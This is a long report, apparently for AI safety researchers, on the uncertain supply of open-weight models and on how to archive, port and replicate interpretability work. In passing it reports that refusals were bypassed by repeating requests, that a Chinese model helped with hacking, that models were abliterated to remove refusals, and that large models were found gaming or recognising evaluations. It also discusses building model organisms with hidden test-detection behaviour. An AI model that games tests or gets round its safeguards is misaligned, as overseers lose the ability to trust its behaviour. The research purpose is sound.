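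Moonshot has kept publishing weights but tightened its terms. In November 2025 the licence for Kimi K2 Thinking added one condition to the permissive MIT licence, requiring companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* describes an extra condition for Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026. A company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Financial Express described almost the same threshold in the Muse licence.

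A university can ignore that clause when it runs the model itself. But K3 is so large that most researchers would have to rent it from a hosting company, and the clause covers companies that offer fine-tuning as well as those that only return replies. If hosts refused the terms, many researchers would lose practical access to the officially open weights. That doesn't seem to have happened so far. K3.1 Pro has the same conditions, and Artificial Analysis counted 19 providers for it in November. Researchers who rent only a model's replies still can't see its activations.

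Mistral offered Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026, said it would publish the weights by the end of the month, and did so on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The licence is more restrictive than that of Mistral Large 3, which was released under Apache 2.0. Anyone who wants to offer Large 4 to others as a service needs a commercial licence, but researchers may still retrain it.

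Moonshot also delivered K3.1 Pro on time. It launched the API version on 23 October and published the weights about twelve days later, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Both companies were quicker than Meta, which took 71 days with Muse Spark 1.2. A delay of two or three weeks hardly matters to a research project, but both companies now sell access first and restrict competing hosts. This matters more because it suggests that they could one day keep a model closed for the sake of revenue, as Meta apparently did with Ember.

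Nvidia has a clearer reason to continue, because open models help sell its chips. It released Nemotron models in March, May and August 2026, and another by November. The smaller ones are also a manageable size. Two other American suppliers, Thinking Machines and Reflection (whose Beam 1.0 scored 18), are young companies with too short a record to judge.

### What a researcher gives up by switching

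Chinese open models differ from Meta's in ways that matter for research, most clearly in their safeguards. AISI reports that the safeguards of recent open models barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, but AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing. Researchers need a model with strong safeguards to measure how much retraining it takes to break them.

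Mistral Large 4 might be a better subject for safety research. Mistral says the released model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate measured among open models. Outsiders can fine-tune the model and test it again.

Moonshot tried a different approach with K3.1 Pro, removing cybersecurity data from its training. On one of Moonshot's internal hacking tests, the model solved 81% of the problems, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The model kept most of its hacking ability, which fits the earlier argument that hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Researchers with enough hardware could test how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the rest.

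Undisclosed training data is a harder problem. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, as Anthropic and American officials allege, some of K3's habits, such as how it refuses requests or describes itself, may have come from Claude. Researchers who found the same flaw in both models might then count it as two independent cases, even if K3 had picked it up from Claude. Outsiders can't determine whether this happened without seeing what Moonshot trained on.

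Chinese developers must also follow their government's rules on political content. A Chinese model may therefore refuse a request because it is politically sensitive rather than dangerous, and experiments on refusals need to distinguish these cases.

Institutions and governments may also restrict the use of Chinese models. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and Texas, among others, barred DeepSeek from official devices. They were mainly worried about the app, which sends users' data to China. Running the weights on a researcher's own machine doesn't, but a public university's lawyers may not make that distinction. Press reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that Washington preferred selective bans on Chinese models to a blanket one. Depending on its wording, a ban could stop an American group from publishing a model organism made from Kimi or Qwen. This risk is a reason to be careful about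 basing a long project on a Chinese model, but hardly a reason to avoid such models altogether.

### The case for using Chinese models anyway

Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders; a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

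Papadatos has a point about publishing dangerous abilities, and one successful defence can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. But the episode shows that a model's origin can matter very little when someone needs a capable tool to run privately. Safety researchers also use models as tools, to attack other models, grade their replies or search them for hidden behaviours, as AuditBench's automated investigator did. GLM or DeepSeek may do those jobs as well as any American model, at much lower cost. On tasks that both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

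Chinese models are also worth studying for their own sake. Many people use Qwen, so a dangerous flaw in it could affect them, whereas Llama no longer had many users by early 2026. For research on how language models work in general, or on whether a method can find a planted flaw, there is no obvious reason a Chinese model would be a worse subject than an American one.

### What fully open models add

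None of this helps with undisclosed data, a problem that fully open models avoid. If a researcher finds that a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, the weights alone let her look for the activations associated with that detection. With the training data, she can also search for texts about AI evaluations that might have taught the model this behavior. With intermediate checkpoints, she can see when the behavior appeared and whether that was before or after the model learned to act as an assistant. If she also has the training code, she can retrain a small version of the model without those texts and see whether the behavior disappears. This experiment comes closest to establishing a cause, and it isn't possible with Kimi, Gemma or Muse.

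Artificial Analysis scores models' openness out of 18. Up to 6 points are for the weights and their licence, and the other 12 are for disclosure of the data and training method. Fourteen models share the top score of 16, including Ai2's Olmo 3 and 3.1, Switzerland's Apertus, and K2-V2 from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi. They lose two points only because the licences on their data require attribution. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gets 15 because Nvidia shares much but not all of its data. The index doesn't count intermediate checkpoints, which Ai2 also publishes.

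Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that Ai2 released the full details of how it trained Olmo 3 to reason, along with the data from the later stages of training. These stages are often the most interesting for safety research because that is when a model learns to refuse, to flatter or to hide its reasoning. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, goes further in one respect by running its training experiments in public, so outsiders can also learn from the failures.

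K2 Horizon, the institute's newer model, scored 18 for capability. It isn't among the fifteen models at the top of the openness ranking, so it may not come with everything K2-V2 did.

Capability is the main weakness of the fully open models. Researchers can't use full training data to explain a behaviour that a small, older model doesn't show. Artificial Analysis gives no score on its current index for any of the fourteen fully open models at the top of its openness ranking, so the index can't be used to compare them with Kimi or Qwen. Their size and age suggest that the gap is large. The largest Olmo model has 32 billion parameters and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. Olmo 3 was about a year old by November 2026, and the best models improved quickly during that year.

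## What can an individual researcher do to reduce the risk?

A researcher can limit how much of her work depends on what Meta, OpenAI or Alibaba publishes next. The quickest precautions take a few minutes, but the most expensive one, repeating the main experiment on a second model family, can use up a large part of a project's budget.

### Recording the exact version

A name such as "Llama 3.1 8B" doesn't identify a model precisely enough for someone else to repeat an experiment. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as risk detectors, lists a model under that name but used an "abliterated" copy, meaning that someone had altered the model to remove its refusals. Readers can tell because the paper also gives the repository. Anyone with only the name would probably download Meta's own version and might get different results.

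The owner of a Hugging Face repository can replace the files in it. Each version of the repository has its own identifier, called a commit, so a researcher who records the repository and commit can later request exactly the same files. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a paper about software that distributes network traffic, is a good example. It lists the repository, the number format of the weights, the first seven characters of the commit and the download date for each of 15 models.

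Twelve of those 15 are conversions that Unsloth made from other developers' models. For a converted file, a careful record also includes the version it was made from. *The Entanglement Wall* compared a four-bit model with a less compressed one but couldn't verify that both came from the same original weights, so it couldn't attribute the differences it found to compression.

Researchers need to take the same care with services. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes a moving alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can point at a new model at any time, from a dated snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also advise researchers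 to report their hardware and software, since both can change a model's output even when the weights are identical.

Even a perfect record of a test doesn't let anyone repeat it once the model has been withdrawn. Michaelov and colleagues point out that this has happened to both of those versions of GPT-3.5.

### Keeping a verified copy

Open-weight models can disappear from their usual download page too. Microsoft's researchers released WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Several people who had already downloaded it uploaded it elsewhere. Such disappearances are uncommon. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 95 of the repositories in its sample, or 0.2%, could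 no longer be reached when they were rechecked. But keeping a copy costs so little that even a small risk justifies it. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B together take up about 260 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Besides the weights, a researcher needs the tokenizer, because a different one would give the model the wrong numbers for the same text. She also needs the configuration file, the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and the code that runs the model, with the versions of the libraries it uses. If the developer published a base model, she should save that too, even if she has no immediate use for it. A dated copy of the licence shows which terms she accepted.

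A researcher can verify a copy of a model by computing a hash of each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing even one weight gives a different string. This is useful when the original is gone. For example, Microsoft's model *Mage-Flow* is no longer on Hugging Face, but someone has uploaded a copy and says the files are unmodified. People who saved the hashes of Microsoft's files can check this, but everyone else has to trust the uploader.

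A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not that either is genuine. In spring 2026 somebody published a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an open-weight model from OpenAI that finds personal information in text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake came with a script that installed software for stealing data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. It had about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated the count. A researcher should therefore get both the link to a model and its hashes from the developer's own site, and not run any script she hasn't read.

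She should also keep her altered models somewhere other than Hugging Face. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the company had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, while thousands of models without safeguards remained. If Hugging Face began to remove those too, it might take down model organisms and the abliterated copies that *The Entanglement Wall* used.

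An archive lets a researcher keep running the experiments she can already do, but it doesn't give her a newer model. The licence also still applies. Google's terms for Gemma 3, for example, can require a user who breaks them to delete every copy.

### Keeping what is needed to rebuild a tool

A probe made for one model won't work on the next, but researchers can usually reuse the labelled examples they trained it on. *The Entanglement Wall*'s configurations record how the researchers split their data, where in the model they read the activations, how they combined the activations from different words and what threshold they chose. Another group could use those choices to train the equivalent probe on a new model, but only if it also had the original texts.

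Researchers who build a model organism should, above all, keep the training examples. If a closed model wrote them, as a version of Claude did for AuditBench, keeping only the prompts is not enough, because the developer may retire that model. For a sparse autoencoder, researchers should save the training settings, the training text and the passages they used to label each feature. The labels won't carry over to a new autoencoder, but the passages can help researchers find its nearest equivalent of an old feature.

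Keeping these records takes more discipline than money. Even with them, the rebuilt tool might not work, since 6,000 transcripts that gave Llama a hidden loyalty might have little effect on a model trained differently. The group should therefore also save the tests it used to confirm the flaw.

Some questions require a fully open model from the start, because archiving cannot recover data that a developer never published. A researcher who wants to know why a model learned to recognise tests should start with a fully open model such as Olmo. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are only sometimes enough to study a model's mechanisms, whereas even a closed model is enough to show that a behaviour is possible.

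### Writing code that works on many models

Developers use different names for the same parts of their models. In NNsight, a free library for studying and changing models' internals, the last layer of GPT-2 is `model.transformer.h[-1]`, while the last layer of Llama 3.1 is `model.model.layers[-1]`. A researcher who keeps these names in one short file can update them for a new model family in an afternoon, rather than having to find them throughout the project's code.

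A researcher can also use a library that already supports many models. *vLLM-Lens*, released through a British government account on GitHub, adds interpretability functions to vLLM, a popular program for running language models quickly. Its developers ran the same evaluation on models from five families, using three lie-detection probes and 371 samples.

| Model | Parameters | H100 chips used | Time |
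|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5, compressed | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s |

The developers also found vLLM-Lens about 45 times faster than TransformerLens, though they measured this on the computer cluster they had tuned it for. vLLM-Lens is less flexible, however, because it works only on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. A researcher who wants to examine a single attention step would have to extend it or use NNsight.

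Portable code saves engineering time, but the researcher still has to retrain each probe, and a library may not yet support the newest architectures.

### Borrowing a large model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers experiment on models too large for their own computers. A team led by Northeastern University runs it with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers access it through NNsight, which the same team developed.

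Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can still complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" after she sets the first layer's output to zero. She writes a few lines of code that name the model, give the sentence, change the first layer and save the final output. NNsight records those lines as a set of instructions instead of running them immediately and, if she has set `remote=True`, sends them to NDIF. NDIF feeds the sentence to a copy of the model that is already loaded, makes her change when the calculation reaches the first layer, and returns only the values she asked to save. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) explains that separating the experiment from the running model lets many people share the same chips and the same loaded model.

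NDIF's *nnsight* documentation shows how to read and change activations and how to compute gradients. A researcher can run the same code on her own machine if the model fits, so she can debug it on a small model before using the shared one.

NDIF's published examples include very large models but no recent ones. The newest, gpt-oss-20b, dates from August 2025. As of April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists that model, Llama 3.1 405B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and offers to load other models on demand. A copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* from June adds DeepSeek R1. It marks the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as "hot" and the two largest models as "warm", presumably meaning that NDIF loads those two only on request. A researcher should check the current list on NDIF's status page before designing a study around a particular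 model.

Hardware limits what NDIF can add. The June copy lists six smaller machines and one large machine with eight H200 chips, which together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Muse Spark Open would fit on the large machine only in compressed form, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would be too big even in its four-bit version.

NSF announced a $9 million grant for the project. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* shows that NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025 and that the award ends on 30 April 2028. A one-year project that starts in January 2027 will finish well before then, but a three-year doctoral project that starts at the same time will continue after the award ends.

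If NDIF's funding ran out, researchers could still use NNsight, which is open source and runs without NDIF. They could continue experiments on small models with almost no change, but experiments on Llama 3.1 405B would stop until they found another machine of similar size. They might not have long to find one. GitHub (2026) announced on 1 July that it would close GitHub Models, its catalogue of hosted models, on 30 July, and existing customers lost access too. NDIF's team might give more notice, but it is sensible to download saved activations during a project and to test the code on a second system.

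One possible second system is the National Research Platform (NRP). NRP's *Available Models* lists gpt-oss-120b, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma and a 397-billion-parameter Qwen as fully supported, and Kimi, GLM-5 and Olmo as under evaluation. NRP provides an API for getting replies from models, but users can also run a model of their own with vLLM. In principle, they could add vLLM-Lens to read the activations. But both platforms depend on NSF, so a cut to its budget could affect them at the same time.

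### Testing the result on a second family

Repeating the main result on a second model family helps a researcher check whether it is a quirk of one company's training. It also prepares the group to leave that company's models quickly if it needs to, because the group will have rebuilt its tools once and will know how to do it again and how long it takes.

This precaution requires the most resources because it takes computing time away from the main study. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, splitting the budget equally between two model families makes the error bars for each about 41% wider than if one family had the whole budget. Giving the first family 80% widens its error bars by only 12%. The uneven split is better for most small groups, which can explore on one model and use the second only to test their one or two most important findings.

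Agreement between two model families is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a researcher finds an effect in Gemma and thinks it equally likely to be a general property of language models or an accident of Gemma's training data. Suppose also that a second model has a 90% chance of showing the effect if it is general, but only a 10% chance if it is an accident and the second model was trained on unrelated data. Finding the effect again would then raise her confidence that it is general from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%.

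But developers train on much of the same web text, and some train on each other's outputs. If that overlap gives the second model a 60% chance of showing the same accident, her confidence rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. These probabilities are all invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate because most developers don't disclose their data. She can still choose a second model that isn't known to derive from the first or from a common teacher. She can also compare the result with a fully open model, whose training data she can search for the likely source of an accident.

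Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *vLLM-Lens* reports that Read and colleagues found signs of gaming evaluations in GLM-5 and of recognising them in Kimi K2.5, both very large models, but did not find the same in smaller ones. A group that tried to repeat such a result on a 27-billion-parameter model might fail because of the model's size rather than its family. It is therefore best to choose a second model of similar ability and decide before the test what would count as a failure.

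### How much safety do several families give?

A researcher planning several years of work may also want to know how likely she is to be left without any new model. Suppose she has tools for three families, and each has a 70% chance of an open-weight successor within a year. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Each family has a 30% chance of no successor. If the three decisions are independent, the chance that none appears is

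0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a common shock that stops all three releases. To keep each family's overall chance at 70%, its chance in a year without a shock, *p*, must satisfy 0.9 × *p* = 0.7, so *p* is about 77.8%. The chance that a family has no successor in such a year is then 22.2%, and the chance that none of the three has one is 0.222³, or about 1.1%. Combining both kinds of year gives

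0.1 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

Each family is as reliable as before, but the risk of getting nothing is four times as high. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of families shows that the later ones add little.

| Families | Chance of no successor if independent | Chance with a 10% common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |

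If a single event could stop every model family, adding a second family halves the risk, but adding a third lowers it by only another three or four percentage points. The risk can't fall below 10%, however many families are added. A small group would usually do better to support two families well than four badly, and to choose two that the same event is unlikely to stop.

Government restrictions are the most obvious possible common shock. By July 2026 both the American and Chinese governments were considering them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. In October China proposed export controls on AI models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the criteria include training with 10^26 calculations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking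 among the world's top ten. Public consultation ran until 15 November. API services would be exempt, so foreign researchers could lose access to the weights of the best Chinese models but still prompt them.

The draft would probably harm small projects less than its scope suggests, because a 27-billion-parameter Qwen is far below the size criterion. The disruption might also be partial. Days after the proposal, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for releasing open models abroad, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). However, Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. They don't establish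 that the draft caused this, but a researcher whose two model families were Qwen and DeepSeek would be badly affected if Beijing became stricter.

A serious attack could lead several governments to act at once. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Companies could also stop releasing weights without any new law if their models reached similar danger thresholds at about the same time. A fall in AI investment might also lead them to stop, because every developer would be more anxious to charge for access. Trouble at Hugging Face would disrupt work on every model family, but only until developers published elsewhere, which they could do.

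Using a model family from another country reduces the risk from one government's decisions, but it doesn't protect against a fall in investment or a danger threshold that every company's models cross. The only protection against those is a project that the group can finish with weights it already has.

### A plan for one year

Suppose three researchers have funding for one year and want to know whether a model behaves worse when they suppress its internal signs that it recognises a test. They choose Gemma 4 31B as their main model because it fits on one chip, has a published base version and is available under the Apache 2.0 licence. Their second model is Qwen3.8 27B, which is similar in size and comes from another country. The shares and durations below are illustrative.

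| Months | Work | Share of computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archive both models, record versions, check licences, run a pilot | 5% |
| 2–3 | Build probes and model organisms on Gemma; rebuild one probe on Qwen | 20% |
| 4–6 | Run the main experiment on Gemma | 35% |
| 7–8 | Repeat the main result on Qwen | 20% |
| 9–10 | Reserve for delays, a new model or a follow-up | 20% |
| 11–12 | Write up and publish | 0% |

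The pilot matters most, because Gemma may be too small to show the behaviour. The group gives Gemma 100 tasks in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If Gemma behaves the same way in both, there is no naturally occurring behaviour to suppress. The group could then switch to a much larger model such as GLM-5, but vLLM-Lens needed 20 high-end chips to run even a compressed version of it. With a small budget, it makes more sense to train a version of Gemma that behaves well only when it detects a test. The study would then show whether the method works on a planted flaw, but not how common the flaw is in real products.

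In month two the group rebuilds one probe on Qwen, mainly to find out how long it takes, and estimates from this that moving all its tools to a new model would take one month. Changing the main model completely would therefore take eight months: one for the tools, three for the main experiment, two for the second family and two for writing. The latest sensible time to switch is the end of month four, and the switch would use up the whole reserve.

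Even before that date, the group should switch only if the new model can do something the question requires and Gemma can't, its licence lets the group publish altered copies, and the group's code runs on it in a one-week trial. A higher benchmark score isn't a good enough reason. If Google closed the Gemma line in month three, the group would carry on, since it already has the weights and an irrevocable licence. The closure would affect its next grant application, in which it could propose Qwen as the main model and point to a working set of tools.

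If a promising model appears in month five or six, it can replace Qwen in the second test. The group will have finished the main experiment on Gemma by then, so it can still compare two families without starting again. If the model appears after month six, the group should keep both original models and use part of the reserve for a short trial of the new one in months nine and ten.

In the last two months, the group publishes its code, training examples, probes and altered models, together with the commit and hash of every file it started from. It puts one copy on Hugging Face and another in a university archive. The group has to confirm beforehand that Qwen's licence allows redistribution, so that check belongs in month one.

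## Could commitments, access programmes or public funding make supply steadier?

Research groups can protect work they have already begun, but they can't make a company publish its next model. Developers could promise to release their older models, or give outsiders deeper access to closed ones. Governments and charities could fund open models. But so far xAI has missed a release date it set six months ahead, OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, and the best-known American grant would pay for about one large training run.

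### Musk's promises for Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has come closest to releasing old models on a schedule. It tends to open the previous generation once the newer one is stable, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

| Model | What Musk said | What xAI published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024: xAI would open it | Base model with 314 billion parameters, March 2024 | Apache 2.0 |
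| Grok 2.5 | Early August 2025: xAI would open Grok 2 | Finished model, August 2025 | xAI's own |
| Grok 3 | August 2025: open "in about 6 months"; February 2026: "Yes", when asked again | Nothing by July 2026 | – |

Musk kept the two release promises he made days or weeks ahead but missed the one he made six months ahead, the only one early enough for researchers to plan around. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes that promise, which pointed to a Grok 3 release in February 2026. Musk's "Yes" that month only repeated the promise, although TechBriefly treated it as fulfilling it. The evidence that no release followed is thin. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises a Reddit discussion that described the model as overdue, and Grok enthusiasts there would probably have noticed if the weights had come out.

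xAI did open other things in 2026. In January it published the recommendation algorithm of the social network X, and in July the code of Grok Build, its programming agent. Security researchers had found that Grok Build was copying users' entire code repositories to xAI's servers without clear consent, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026). Anyone can now check how the agent reads files and runs commands, but the release doesn't include the weights of Grok 4.5, the model behind it.

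xAI has never published both the base and finished weights of one Grok generation, so outside researchers can't measure what its later training changed. The Verge reported that xAI released Grok-1 as a base model it had not trained for dialogue. For Grok 2.5, the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists the finished weights but no base weights, training data or training code.

xAI states that Grok 2.5 needs eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Its page showed 7,813 downloads in a month, a tiny fraction of the figure for gpt-oss-120b. The licence also limits commercial derivatives, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The current text, from xAI (2025), carries the date 4 November 2025, about ten weeks after the release, so anyone who downloaded the model in August should have kept a copy of the terms as they stood then.

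Even when the company keeps to a schedule like this, outside researchers get the weights late. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and would have been a year old on its promised release date. Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year, so even a model that led the field at launch would by then be about 14 points behind, too far to help answer most questions about current products.

Developers could make such promises stronger by naming the model, the date, the licence and whether the base version is included. They could also deposit the weights with an outside body instructed to publish them on that date. Software buyers have long used similar escrow arrangements in case a supplier fails. Escrow might be useful in cases like xAI's, because a post on X doesn't bind whoever runs the company next. Machine Heart's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reported in mid-2026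 that xAI had disbanded and that another model would be open-sourced later in the year.

### Keeping old weights without publishing them

Anthropic has made a promise that is easier to keep. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One stated reason is that retiring models restricts research on them.

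Outsiders can't use the weights Anthropic keeps in storage, but the company's future management could decide to give them access. If Anthropic had deleted Claude 2, nobody could examine it again.

In the meantime, researchers lose hosted access to the models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* guarantees 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after releasing it, and plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute used both for comparison in July, when it estimated how far Chinese open models lag in hacking. Anyone who repeats that work in February will still be able to run GLM-5.2, but will have to look for the Claude models on other services, such as Amazon's Bedrock, which sets its own retirement dates.

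Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat site and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally but makes no such commitment for other models, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Researchers can also request access to certain other retired models in special cases.

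Publishing the weights would spare Anthropic that cost. Releasing a model as old as Claude 2 would probably add little danger, since people can already download much stronger models. But attackers could practise on it, and it may resemble newer Claudes more closely than the unrelated open models they have used before.

### What the access programmes offer

Researchers could do without open weights for many purposes if developers gave them enough access to closed models. In *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed giving outsiders the minimum access their research requires. The types of access in their full report, *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, include sampling from a model with chosen settings, fine-tuning it, and inspecting its parameters and activations. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits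 need access to a model's internals as well as its outputs.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it treats as the minimum an audit needs. It points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also claims that their results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. That claim is now harder to defend. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so evaluators looking for deception now need access to the internals too. Apollo's own finding about Muse Spark is an example.

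The current programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly subsidise black-box access. The table is based on OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* and the companies' technical documentation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year | $1,000 in credits, rarely more | Credits and higher usage limits |
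| Who can apply | Researchers at institutions and non-profits | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers a priority | Academics, including doctoral students |
| Company's review | Every three months | Monthly | Monthly |
| Fine-tuning | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | Not through its own API | On Vertex AI, but not in the Gemini API as of November 2025 |
| Activations and gradients | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |

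A $1,000 credit pays for little research on agents. The AI Security Institute paid $12.50 per task to run Opus 4.5 on some of its hacking tests, and at that price the credit would cover 80 tasks.

Each company chooses whom it helps. OpenAI checks whether a proposal fits its research priorities. Anthropic may reject applications for any reason and doesn't explain its decisions, partly because it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. Google says it will grant and remove access "at Google's discretion". Its programme was still running in June 2026, according to a copy of Google's page in Tech Dev Notes (2026). Researchers can avoid the application by paying for the API, but they still have to follow the company's rules and can still lose access to the model.

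Outside researchers can also lose a feature while the model stays in service. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. But on 7 May 2026 it told customers that it was closing self-serve fine-tuning, and that same day it shut out organisations that had never used the feature. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the models underneath. A group that had planned to use fine-tuning for the first time in June 2026, to test how well GPT models' safeguards survive retraining, would therefore have had no notice.

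Google stopped offering fine-tuning through its Gemini API in May 2025, when it retired the last model that supported the feature. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* says the company plans to restore it and directs users to Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in the meantime. Anthropic's help page refers researchers to a fine-tuning preview for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's platform, but Anthropic retired that model from its own API in April 2026.

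In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's replies are, from the newest version of its API. In older versions, its recent models accept only the default value. Researchers lower the temperature to make runs easier to compare, or raise it to look for rare behaviour, so Anthropic no longer fully provides even the sampling access in Bucknall and Trager's list.

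*Model access for third parties*, a July 2026 discussion, suggests that this is because companies currently have little incentive to build fine-tuning services that they could safely give to outside groups. Nardo (2026), in *Third-party model access*, calls the difference between what employees and outsiders can use the "model access gap". Nardo argued in one post that the gap is important, and in another the next day admitted having no great ideas for closing it.

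### Supervised access to internals

Developers could let outsiders run experiments on a closed model's internals without handing over the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric already lets researchers do this with open models. A company would need stricter limits, because someone who collected enough activations could learn a good deal about how to copy the model. It would also need staff to check requests and watch for leaks.

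RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, held workshops on these problems and produced a matrix that matches kinds of access to closed models with their risks. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers and evaluators agree on what "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" mean, and that security concerns not hinder safety-critical evaluations. Agreed definitions would make it easier to see what access a company had promised and whether it had later reduced that access.

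But RUSI's work is about third-party evaluation, and a university group pursuing its own idea may not be an approved evaluator. Anthropic reserves its non-public models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". Wider access to internals would help interpretability researchers most if a body outside the company chose the projects and access lasted for a fixed term, say two years. Companies had no legal duty to offer such access in 2024, when Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* found that the EU's AI Act set no minimum conditions for outside access and that British and American proposals weren't binding.

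### Protection for people who test closed models

Safety researchers often need to break a service's rules to test whether a model will help with something it should refuse. Anthropic does not exempt participants in its programme from its usage policy, and it takes action when an organisation's prompts violate the policy too often. It may exempt researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee, which favours people with contacts inside the company. It directs people who study ways around its safeguards to a bug bounty programme. OpenAI tells researchers whose accounts it has suspended to appeal.

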